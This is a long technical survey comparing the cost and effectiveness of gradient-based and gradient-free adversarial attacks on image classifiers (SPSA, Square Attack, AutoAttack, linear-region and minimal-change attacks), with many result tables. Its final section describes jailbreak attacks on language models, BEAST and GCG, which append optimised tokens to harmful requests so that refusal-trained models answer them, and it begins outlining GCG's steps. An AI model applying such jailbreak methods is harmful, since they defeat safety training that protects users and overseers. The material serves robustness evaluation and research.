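Here f is the loss, h is a small step and eᵢ changes only number i. Each number takes two queries, so a full gradient takes 301,056. *ZOO* (Chen, 2017) introduced an attack that estimates the gradient for only a few coordinates at a time and updates just those. On large images, the attack also searches a coarser version of the change, which has fewer numbers, and samples the more important pixels more often.

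Changing all the pixels at once makes better use of each query. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) uses natural evolution strategies (NES), which add random noise to the whole image and estimate the gradient of the average loss over the noisy copies. An earlier version of the paper, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), derives a formula for this gradient that needs only values of the loss. For Gaussian noise of size σ, the formula becomes

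∇f(x) ≈ (1/(n·σ)) · Σᵢ f(x + σuᵢ) · uᵢ

where u₁ to uₙ are n random directions. Directions that lead to a higher loss get more weight, so the sum tends to point uphill.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method from 1992, tests each random direction together with its opposite. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned it into an attack with the estimate

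gᵢ = [ f(x + δvᵢ) − f(x − δvᵢ) ] / (2δ) · vᵢ

in which every entry of vᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The attack averages n of these estimates, takes a step, and brings the image back inside the permitted range, as PGD does.

| Attack | Cost of one step | What the attack learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | One forward and one backward pass | The exact gradient |
| ZOO | Two queries per coordinate | The derivatives for those coordinates |
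| NES | n queries | A rough gradient |
| SPSA | 2n queries | A rough gradient |
| Square Attack | One query | Whether one random patch helps |

If the loss is nearly linear, an SPSA estimate from n directions in d dimensions has a cosine similarity of about √(n/(n + d)) with the true gradient. For an ImageNet input, 256 directions give a similarity of 0.04, and 8,192 give 0.23. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, 256 directions give 0.28.

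### How many evaluations the estimators need

Uesato and colleagues compared the three estimators on undefended networks. On CIFAR-10, all three reduced a network's accuracy from 94.5% to 0% within 32,768 model evaluations per image. SPSA had reduced it to below 5% after 2,048 evaluations, fewer than it would take to measure each of the 3,072 derivatives once.

The attack took much more work on ImageNet. The researchers attacked a ResNet-50 on 100 images with ε = 2/255, for at most 300 steps. The table shows the model's accuracy after the attack for different numbers of gradient estimates averaged per step.

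| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES perform almost identically, which supports Uesato and colleagues' view that the choice of gradient-free optimiser matters little. ZOO does much worse, but they ran it without the importance sampling and dimension reduction designed for large images. Its small steps also covered little of the image. If each estimate covers one coordinate, 300 steps of 256 estimates can update at most 76,800 coordinates, about half of the input.

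The bottom row allows nearly 2.5 million estimates per image. Most attacks finished well before their limit, but BIM needs only a few steps to fool most undefended networks at this ε. Uesato and colleagues describe gradient-free optimisers as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones. They chose large batches to make the attack reliable rather than to save queries.

The gap remains on adversarially trained networks. One such CIFAR-10 network had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images.

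Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, tested how far extra computation could close the gap. They ran SPSA for 100 steps with 8,192 samples per step, or 819,200 evaluations, and limited the gradient-based attacks to 2,000 evaluations. They tested each attack on 1,000 images per model. The table shows the remaining accuracy of nine kinds of defended model under each attack. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

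| Dataset | Training of the model | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Adversarial, with a fast FGSM variant | 88.8% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, with PGD | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| MNIST | TRADES | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Adversarial, with a fast FGSM variant | 60.4% | 66.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, with PGD | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with a fast FGSM variant | 43.4% | 49.1% |
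| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with PGD | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 59.3% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Restricted hidden space | 27.1% | 42.1% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with a different loss. SPSA did worse than PGD in every row, by 0.9 to 15 percentage points, despite having what Schwinn and colleagues call 400 times the computational budget. That ratio counts model evaluations. Each PGD evaluation includes a backward pass, and each SPSA sample may need one or two forward passes, so SPSA used somewhere between about 140 and 410 times as much computation as PGD.

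Schwinn and colleagues also measured how long each attack took to match PGD's result on an NVIDIA GTX 1080. Their own gradient-based attack, which averages gradients from earlier steps, took 74% of PGD's time. The B&B attack, which uses gradients to follow the decision boundary, took 389%. They list no time for SPSA because it never matched PGD's result. A graphics card can test all the directions of one SPSA step in parallel, so on a single image the gap between SPSA and PGD may be smaller in seconds than in evaluations, but faster evaluations would not have improved the final accuracy.

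### How Square Attack works

Square Attack does not estimate a gradient. It is an iterative random search, and its speed comes from the candidates that it draws. The version for a limit on the largest change works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour channel up by ε or down by ε at random.
2. Run the model and record the loss, which is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class.
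3. Take the current side length from a fixed schedule and place a square of that size at a random position.
4. For each colour channel, draw one random sign. Set every pixel in the square to its original value plus ε or minus ε accordingly, and clip it to the valid range.
5. Run the model. If the loss has fallen, keep the square. Otherwise restore what was there before.
6. Stop when the loss drops below zero, because the label has then changed. Otherwise go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

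The first squares cover 5% of an ImageNet image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves this share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On a 224 × 224 image, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 25 after 50 queries, 13 after 1,000 and 3 after 8,000. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare this schedule to the shrinking step size of a gradient-based optimiser. Large squares change the loss a lot early on, and small ones make finer corrections once most large changes would undo earlier gains.

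Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and three undefended networks. They limited the change to each pixel value to ε = 0.05, or about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale, and allowed up to 10,000 queries per image. The table compares Square Attack with Bandits, which estimates gradients and reuses information from earlier steps. The last column, calculated from the others, counts each failure as 10,000 queries.

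| Network | Attack | Failures | Median queries, successes only | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Square Attack | 0.3% | 24 | 197 | 226 |
| Inception-v3 | Bandits | 3.4% | 218 | 957 | 1,264 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.0% | 11 | 73 | 73 |
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 1.4% | 136 | 727 | 857 |
| VGG-16 | Square Attack | 0.0% | 1 | 31 | 31 |
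| VGG-16 | Bandits | 2.0% | 36 | 394 | 586 |

When failed attacks are counted, Bandits needs 6 to 19 times as many queries as Square Attack. Square Attack's median of 1 query on VGG-16 means that its random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

Square Attack's median of 11 queries on ResNet-50 is also below ten BIM steps, which take as much compute as 20 to 30 forward passes. But ε = 0.05 is a generous limit, and BIM would probably need only a step or two if it stopped as soon as the label changed. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, ten steps were enough for BIM to fool Inception-v3 almost every time at less than a sixth of this ε. The lower median therefore does not make Square Attack faster than BIM here.

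### Why squares beat estimated gradients

An attack that estimates gradients uses all the queries in a step on small probes before moving the image. In Square Attack, every query tests a candidate that could itself be the adversarial example, and the search keeps any candidate that makes progress. The candidates also use nearly the whole permitted change. Successful attacks under this kind of limit usually end with almost every pixel changed by plus or minus ε, so Square Attack tries only those two values and needs no search for how far to move each pixel.

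The patches also reduce the search space. Each candidate has two position coordinates and three signs, so a 50-pixel square on a 224 × 224 image has 245,000 possibilities. Choosing a sign separately for every input number would give 2 to the power of 150,528 possibilities.

The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose first layer passes small square filters over the image. A filter responds most strongly when the change fills its whole window. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of changed pixels, the shape closest to a square contains the largest number of complete windows. With a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 windows, a 3 × 12 strip contains 10, and 36 scattered pixels usually contain none.

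Tests on ResNet-50 show how much each choice contributes. All these versions fooled the network on every image.

| Pixels changed together | Signs | Starting point | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Random for each pixel | Stripes | 401 |
| Scattered | One per colour channel | Stripes | 339 |
| Square | Random for each pixel | Stripes | 153 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | Stripes | 93 |
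| Square | One per colour channel | Random noise | 91 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Stripes | 73 |

The search rule is the same in every row, so better candidates alone cut the number of queries by more than a factor of five. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) gives further evidence with a different optimiser, which moves a group of candidates towards one another. Searching over squares raised its success rate and reduced the number of queries it needed.

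The advantage depends on the kind of limit. When the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, a larger change in one place leaves less for the rest of the image, so Square Attack has to move its allowance from one patch to another. Under this limit, it failed on 7.1% of the images on Inception-v3 and averaged 1,100 queries when it succeeded. SimBA, which tests one fixed direction after another, failed on 35.5% and averaged 651 queries. On the images where every tested attack succeeded, Square Attack needed 352 queries and SimBA 647.

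Square Attack is less useful to an attacker who wants the smallest possible change. Suya and colleagues conclude from their survey that gradient estimation works better for minimising the change, while gradient-free search works better when the change only has to stay within a fixed limit. The results in the 2025 paper *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* fit this pattern. Square Attack fooled the model on all 100 test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The paper's own method, which averages the loss over random samples, made much smaller changes but succeeded less often on ImageNet.

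### When the gradient misleads

Gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless although adversarial examples exist, can happen by accident and has several causes.

One cause of PGD's failure is numerical. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the right class approaches 1. If the model multiplies all its scores by a large constant, its answers stay the same but the probabilities move towards 0 and 1. At ordinary computer precision, the gradient then rounds to exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model on which this happened for almost every pixel. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

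A model may also contain a step that has no useful derivative. Uesato and colleagues attacked a classifier that compresses each image as a JPEG file before classifying it. Adversarial images made against the same network without compression reduced the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet to 15%. SPSA, which needs only the model's final output, reduced it to 0%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 75% to about 10% for PixelDefend, a defence that cleans each image through a long optimisation before classifying it. The cleaning made every query slow, so the researchers tested only 100 images.

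PGD can sometimes overcome gradient masking with many restarts, but a gradient-free attack can then be faster. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the defences Clean Logit Pairing and Logit Squeezing on MNIST. One run of PGD reduced accuracy to 62.4% and 70.6%, respectively. With 10,000 restarts, PGD reduced it to 4.1% and 5.0%, while a single run of Square Attack with at most 20,000 queries reduced it to 6.1% and 2.6%. Even with one gradient step per restart, 10,000 restarts would take as much computation as 20,000 to 30,000 forward passes. With 100 steps per restart, PGD would need at least 100 times as much computation as Square Attack's full budget.

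Restarts did not always make PGD as strong as Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked another MNIST model under a Euclidean limit of 2.0, after it had been adversarially trained against a limit on the largest change to any pixel. PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 59.8% with 100 restarts, while Square Attack reduced it to 16.7% in one run of up to 10,000 queries.

### AutoAttack and its 5,000 queries

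Croce and Hein combined Square Attack with three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test for defences that needs no tuning. An image counts as fooled if any of the four attacks succeeds:

- APGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and continues from the best image found so far. It makes 100 steps.
- Targeted APGD aims at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each. Its loss divides one difference between scores by another, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect.
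- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also with 100 steps for each of nine classes.
- Square Attack has one run of 5,000 queries.

On an image where every attack fails, the two APGD attacks together take 1,000 gradient steps, which require as much computation as 2,000 to 3,000 forward passes. Square Attack uses 5,000 forward passes on the same image. Croce and Hein say APGD is the fastest of the components.

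They applied AutoAttack to 49 defended models without randomness. The table shows the accuracy left by each attack on seven of them.

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% |
| CIFAR-10, controlled level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% |
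| CIFAR-10, alternative to cross-entropy training | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% |
| CIFAR-10, Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% |
| MNIST, provable defence | 98.38% | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 63.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% |

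The k-winners-take-all model is the clearest case of Square Attack finding errors that gradient-based attacks missed. Each layer keeps only its largest activations, so the output jumps whenever a tiny change to the image alters which ones those are. The gradient describes the output only up to the next jump. FAB found no errors, and the better of the two APGD attacks left 32.34% accuracy, compared with 20.44% for Square Attack. Even 20.44% overstated the model's robustness, because the standard budget had stopped Square Attack early. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, it left 8.0% accuracy on a sample of 500 images.

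The second and third models have a different problem. Square Attack far outperforms APGD with cross-entropy on both, which correctly indicates that something is wrong with the APGD attack. But the gradient is still usable, and targeted APGD, which uses a better loss, is stronger than Square Attack. On the model with Jacobian regularisation, Square Attack misses nearly all the adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks find.

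As usual, the gradient-free attack needs more computation on the adversarially trained ImageNet model. APGD with cross-entropy fools 51% of the images that the model classifies correctly, using 100 steps, or the equivalent of 200 to 300 forward passes. Square Attack fools 26%. Averaged over all these images, its failed attempts alone take about 3,700 forward passes per image, so it uses at least 12 times as much computation as APGD for half as many successes.

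### Testing the 2019 guideline

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that gradient-free attacks "should almost always do worse than gradient-based attacks", so they use gradient-free attacks to check for gradient masking. They reason that an attacker with full access to the model can do everything an outsider can, and more. That is true, but an attacker with full access can also run Square Attack, so it doesn't follow that every gradient-based method beats every gradient-free one.

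The results for the 49 models allow a rough test of the guideline. Square Attack left lower accuracy than APGD with cross-entropy on 16 models, so the guideline would fail for about a third of them if Square Attack were compared only with this ordinary gradient-based attack. Compared with the best of the three gradient-based attacks, Square Attack did better on nine models, tied on one and did worse on 39. Six of the 16 apparent exceptions therefore disappear with a better choice of loss, target or gradient-based method.

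All but one of the remaining ten are MNIST models. An MNIST image has 784 numbers, fewer than the 5,000 queries in the budget, and the limit of ε = 0.3 lets each pixel move by almost a third of its range. Both facts favour random search. For the provable defence, a proof guarantees at least 93.32% accuracy under any attack within the limit. Square Attack's 93.97% therefore overstates the model's worst-case accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points, while the best gradient-based result overstates it by at least 0.9 points.

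Carlini and colleagues also want the rule to hold for each image. It does on the adversarially trained ImageNet model, where all the other attacks together fooled only one image in 1,000 that targeted APGD had missed. The opposite is true on the adversarially trained MNIST model. Of the 10,000 test images, the three gradient-based attacks together fooled only about six that Square Attack had missed, and Square Attack fooled about 200 more images than the best of the three.

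The guideline works well as a warning sign on larger images, but a gradient-free attack that does worse than a gradient-based one does not prove that the gradients are sound. On Schwinn and colleagues' restricted-hidden-space model, SPSA left 42.1% accuracy and PGD 27.1%, as the guideline predicts for a model with sound gradients, but two better gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy to 0.0%. The model's defence is the Prototype Conformity Loss, which nearly halved BIM's success in the ColorFool tests, so BIM's poor results there are probably due more to BIM's weakness than to the defence.

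Carlini and colleagues name randomised models as the main class that defeats gradient-free attacks. Random search compares two losses to decide whether to keep a patch, and noise in the model can reverse the comparison. Croce and Hein tested Square Attack on an ensemble with random noise, averaging 20 forward passes for each comparison and limiting the attack to 1,000 iterations to save time. Square Attack lowered accuracy from 82.39% to 78.61%, while APGD, which averaged 20 gradients per step, lowered it to 48.81%.

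### Models without a usable gradient

Some models have no gradient-based attack to compare with. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a value exceeds 0.5, and gives the same output for every input that reaches the same final branch. The derivative of its output is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the thresholds. Combining many trees gives more possible outputs, but the output still changes only in steps.

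*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) notes that researchers have found adversarial examples for such models, including decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines. Tree ensembles are common in malware and intrusion detection, and *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) cites earlier work reporting that an attacker can easily evade them using only the models' decisions. The paper also describes gradient-free methods as better suited to security data in general, because many of the features can take only discrete values, such as whole numbers.

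Suya and colleagues go further and call gradient estimation illogical for non-differentiable models. A tree model's score changes only when an input crosses a threshold. A small probe usually doesn't cross one, so both queries return the same score and the estimated gradient is zero. A random search with larger changes can cross a threshold and detect the change in score. The attacker could also train a neural network to imitate the tree model and use it as a surrogate.

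### Where query-efficient attacks stand now

Square Attack remains a standard test of robustness six years after it became part of AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack to measure robustness and describes it as a popular benchmark. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest attacks that use the model's scores need only dozens of queries, while those that use only the label need thousands. The same paper names BruSLe, which learns which few pixels to change, as the state of the art for attacks that limit how many pixels may change.

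Recent work has tried to make the search more efficient by guiding its direction. Square Attack's loss compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class, which keeps the search moving toward the nearest decision boundary. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) points out that cross-entropy loss doesn't provide this guidance, so the search may drift between several wrong classes. Its method picks one wrong class early in the attack and targets it from then on.

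Random search works less well when the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists two weaknesses of Square Attack: these targeted attacks, and results that vary between architectures and datasets.

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) and *Random Logit Scaling* propose defences that interfere with score-based attacks. For example, multiplying all the scores by a random positive factor never changes the predicted class, but it can make a useless patch appear to improve the attack. An attacker who has the weights can leave out the random factor and run PGD, so such a defence widens the gap between score-based attacks and PGD without making the underlying classifier more robust.

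## The linear-region attack: 150 hours against 18 hours per threshold

Square Attack and PGD look for any change within a given size limit that fools the model. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, describe a gradient-free attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model, so one run covers every size limit. Attacking 500 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card took 150 hours with this attack and about 18 hours per size limit with PGD.

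### A network made of linear pieces

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 2x − 1) outputs zero for x below 0.5 and has a slope of 2 above it. As long as no unit in the network switches between these two states, the scores follow a fixed linear formula, f(z) = Vz + a, where z is the input. The inputs that leave every unit in the same state form a region with flat sides, defined by one inequality for each hidden unit.

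Within one region, the smallest change that turns an image x of class c into class l is the solution of

minimise ‖z − x‖ subject to (Vₗ − V_c) · z + aₗ − a_c ≥ 0,

with z inside the region and every pixel value between 0 and 1. Vₗ is the row of V for class l, so the inequality requires class l to score at least as high as class c. All the conditions are linear and the distance is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a local minimum. Solving the problem for every wrong class in every region would give the exact smallest change, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the network.

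### Searching the regions at random

The attack therefore samples regions:

1. Find the training image closest to x that belongs to a likely wrong class, and move it towards x in a straight line for as long as the model still gives a wrong answer.
2. Draw a random point near the best adversarial image so far.
3. Check which units are active there. If the attack has already searched that region, draw again.
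4. Solve the convex problem in the new region, and keep the solution if it is closer to x.
5. Stop after 400 or 500 draws, then start again from another wrong class.

The draws stay close to the current best image. Their distance from it is u^γ times the current size of the change, where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and γ is 6 or 9. With γ = 9, the distance is less than 0.2% of that size in half of all draws. The direction also leans towards x in 80% of draws.

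In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) compared an earlier version of the attack with an exact method on 50 MNIST images and two networks with at most 65 hidden units. The attack found the smallest possible change for all 50 images, taking about two seconds per image on one network and under half a second on the other. The exact method needed more than 1,000 seconds per image.

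Random sampling gives no such guarantee on larger networks. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Leino and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a systematic search of the regions around an image, which can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance.

### Gradient-free but not black-box

The attack needs the model's weights to compute the linear formula in each region. It also uses derivatives, since the rows of V are the gradients of the class scores. Croce and colleagues call it gradient-free because it doesn't move the image by gradient descent on a loss, so there is no step size to tune.

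The solver uses gradient descent on the convex problem. Each iteration multiplies vectors by the matrix of inequalities, which has one row per hidden unit and one column per input value. For the CIFAR-10 network in the timing test, with 375,000 units and 3,072 inputs, that matrix would have more than a billion entries. The solver avoids storing it by computing the same products with forward and backward passes through the network. This let the attack run on a graphics card, more than a thousand times as fast as the 2018 version, and handle networks with up to 2.9 million units.

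### The timing test

Croce and colleagues timed four attacks on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change to the image plus a weighted loss, and uses a binary search to choose the weight. They ran PGD with 10,000 restarts of 40 steps each.

The last four columns show robust accuracy, the share of the 500 images that the network still classified correctly when the attack could change each image by up to the given Euclidean distance.

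| Attack | Time for 500 images | Limits covered | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Under 1 minute | All | 72.2% | 51.2% | 33.8% | 20.8% |
| PGD | 18 hours | One | 67.6% | 42.2% | 23.4% | 14.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 55 hours | All | 69.4% | 43.2% | 21.6% | 9.2% |
| Linear-region | 150 hours | All | 69.0% | 43.4% | 22.0% | 9.8% |

On this network, the extra time bought nothing. PGD or Carlini-Wagner did slightly better than the linear-region attack at every limit.

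DeepFool is fast because it stops at the first image that crosses the decision boundary and doesn't try to make the change smaller. Restarts took up most of PGD's 18 hours but achieved little here, since a single run of 40 steps already reduced accuracy to 68.6% at a limit of 0.1 and 18.2% at 0.4.

The linear-region attack searched up to 400 regions from each of three starting points, with about 500 solver iterations per region, for a total of up to about 600,000 iterations per image. PGD took 400,000 gradient steps per image. The linear-region attack therefore used at most about 1.5 times as many iterations, but it took about eight times as long. A solver iteration may need more passes than a PGD step. Batching probably matters too, because *Linear Region Attack*, the code that Croce and colleagues published with their paper, handles only one image at a time, whereas PGD can process many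 images or restarts together.

### What the extra time bought on other models

The attack was more useful on other networks. Croce and colleagues tested three networks on each of three datasets, at five size limits per network. For each case, they took the lowest robust accuracy any attack reached and measured how much higher robust accuracy was under each of the other attacks. The table shows the largest gap for each attack, in percentage points.

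| Dataset | DeepFool | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Linear-region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.0 | 50.4 | 61.2 | 5.0 |
| German traffic signs | 11.4 | 12.6 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.2 | 20.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Someone who relied on any of the other three attacks could badly overestimate a model's robustness. The worst case was an MNIST network adversarially trained against a limit on the largest change to any pixel. At a Euclidean limit of 2.0, its accuracy was 53.6% under PGD and 64.4% under Carlini-Wagner, but only 3.2% under the linear-region attack. Square Attack exposed the same weakness in a network trained this way.

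The attack also did well on eight small networks trained so that their robustness could be partly proved. It reduced accuracy to the lowest or joint lowest level in 39 of 40 cases, and on one MNIST network it reduced accuracy to 4.8%, compared with 27.0% for PGD. On two CIFAR-10 networks with 2.9 million units, tested on only 100 images, the accuracy it left was always within three percentage points of the result for PGD with 1,000 restarts.

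### One size limit or all of them

PGD is a fixed-threshold attack. Each run searches for an adversarial example within one limit, so a new limit requires a new run. DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the linear-region attack are minimal-change attacks, which return the size of the smallest change they found for each image. The robust accuracy at any limit is then the share of images whose smallest found change exceeds that limit.

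PGD takes 18 hours per threshold, or 90 hours for the five thresholds that Croce and colleagues tested. It takes longer than Carlini-Wagner's 55 hours once there are four thresholds, and longer than the linear-region attack's 150 hours once there are nine.

These totals assume that PGD attacks every image at every limit. But once PGD finds a change of length 0.1 that makes the model misclassify an image, it doesn't need to attack that image again at 0.2. If run time is proportional to the number of images attacked, skipping such images cuts the total for the five limits from 90 hours to about 56. With evenly spaced limits up to 0.4, PGD's total would then exceed 150 hours at about 16 limits instead of nine.

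PGD can also search for the smallest change that works on each image by halving the search range with each run. Seven runs would take 126 hours and narrow the range to 1/128 of its original width. The linear-region attack therefore has no clear time advantage even for producing a full curve of accuracy against the size of the change. For a defence claimed to be robust at one limit, PGD is eight times as fast.

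### Five limits on one Titan V

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) compared PGD with minimal-change attacks by adding up PGD's time over five perturbation limits, skipping images on which it had already fooled the model. The minimal-change attacks needed only one run. The paper's own attack, also called PDPGD, looks for the smallest change too, but it adjusts the weight on the loss at every step. It raises the weight while the model still classifies the image correctly and lowers it once the model is wrong, so it doesn't need Carlini-Wagner's binary search.

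The table shows results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on an NVIDIA Titan V. Robust accuracy is the average over three networks and five Euclidean limits. FAB is the boundary-following attack also included in AutoAttack, and DDN is the attack from the AdvCF timing test.

| Attack | Forward passes per iteration | Backward passes per iteration | Seconds | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1 | One per class | 13 | 44.8% |
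| DDN | 1 | 1 | 165 | 37.8% |
| PDPGD, 10 restarts | 1 | 1 | 1,157 | 36.1% |
| PDPGD, 100 restarts | 1 | 1 | 10,054 | 35.9% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 1 | 1 | 12,267 for five limits | 36.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1 | 1 | 15,230 | 37.5% |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 2 | One per class | 20,590 | 36.6% |

PGD takes about 2,450 seconds in total per limit. It is about four times as fast as PDPGD with 100 restarts for one limit, but slower for all five. PDPGD with ten restarts is faster than PGD in both cases.

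The amount of computation per iteration is a poor predictor of an attack's total run time. DeepFool does some of the most computation per iteration in the table but has the shortest run time, because it needs so few iterations. DDN and Carlini-Wagner use the same number of passes per iteration, but Carlini-Wagner was set to run 90 times as many iterations and took 92 times as long.

Matyasko and Chau also timed CornerSearch and the One Pixel attack, which use only forward passes, under a limit on the number of changed pixels.

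| Attack | Uses gradients | Seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDPGD, 10 restarts | Yes | 1,316 | 27.3% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | Yes | 12,361 for five limits | 35.2% |
| One Pixel | No | 22,928 for five limits | 51.7% |
| CornerSearch | No | 23,603 | 30.5% |

CornerSearch beat PGD but took almost twice as long, and PDPGD beat both in far less time, except at the smallest pixel limits. At one pixel, CornerSearch did better than PDPGD on all three networks. It left the ordinarily trained network with 56.5% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for PDPGD even with 100 restarts. At three pixels, CornerSearch beat PDPGD with ten restarts on both adversarially trained networks. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so a search can cover single-pixel changes fairly thoroughly.

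### Faster attacks with better results

Gradient-based attacks have since overtaken the linear-region attack. Croce and Hein (2019) introduced FAB in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. FAB uses the same local linear formula but ignores the sides of the region. It moves the image to the decision boundary that the formula predicts, pulls it back towards the original, and computes a new formula there. One such step replaces the hundreds of solver iterations that the linear-region attack runs on each region.

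The linear-region attack left an average robust accuracy of 37.0% across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and five Euclidean limits. On the same 500 images per network, FAB left an average of 36.4% with ten restarts and 35.6% with 100. FAB with ten restarts took 1,209 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, or about ten minutes for 500. This is roughly 900 times as fast as the linear-region attack, although the two timings may come from different graphics cards.

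Whether PGD is faster than FAB can depend on how researchers add up PGD's time. Croce and Hein ran PGD on every image at all five limits, and it took 2.6 times as long as FAB with 100 restarts. Matyasko and Chau skipped images on which the attack had already succeeded, and PGD took 0.6 times as long as FAB, even though each restart had more than three times as many steps as in Croce and Hein's test. Differences in hardware and software may also have contributed.

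PGD's poor results in 2019 were also partly due to its settings. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with the largest gap, PGD with 10,000 restarts left 32.4% accuracy at a limit of 1.25, compared with 13.0% for the linear-region attack. After Matyasko and Chau tuned its step size and loss, PGD left 11.5% accuracy on 1,000 images with an eighth as many gradient steps.

Even after tuning, PGD greatly overestimated robustness on the MNIST network where its estimate had been furthest off. At a limit of 1.5, the tuned version left 75.3% accuracy, close to the 74.8% from 10,000 restarts. The linear-region attack had left 25.8%, which was also an overestimate, since FAB reduced accuracy to 12.2% and PDPGD, on 1,000 images, reduced it to 9.0%.

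## Language models: where a gradient-free attack was the faster one

Gradients are less useful for attacking language models than image models because text cannot change by small amounts as an image can. In a 2024 test on one graphics card, the gradient-free attack BEAST succeeded more often within a minute than the gradient-based attack GCG. Its lead shrank when both attacks had two minutes, and newer versions of GCG have since outperformed BEAST in a test that gave every attack the same computation limit.

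The attacks in these tests are jailbreaks. They add text to a harmful request so that a model trained to refuse such requests answers it.

### Why a gradient helps less with text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. An image attack can follow the gradient in small steps. A text attack has to swap one whole token for another, because nothing lies between them. The gradient gives an estimate of what a swap would do:

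change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

Here e_old and e_new are the lists of numbers that represent the two tokens. The estimate is reliable only over short distances, and e_new is usually far from e_old. The attack can therefore use the gradient to choose candidate replacements, but it needs a forward pass to check whether one works.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, compared 14 text attacks and found that this testing is essential. HotFlip, which uses the gradient to choose a swap and doesn't test it, did significantly worse than every other attack. Two attacks that optimise a continuous version of the text and then convert it back into tokens also trailed most of the others. The comparison did not include a version of PGD that also takes this approach. Geisler et al. (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, report that it is up to ten times as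 fast as attacks that swap tokens, with equally good results.

### What a step of each attack costs

GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). In its usual configuration, it adds 20 tokens to the request and improves them over 500 steps:

1. One forward and one backward pass estimate the effect of every possible replacement at each of the 20 positions.
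2. The attack shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
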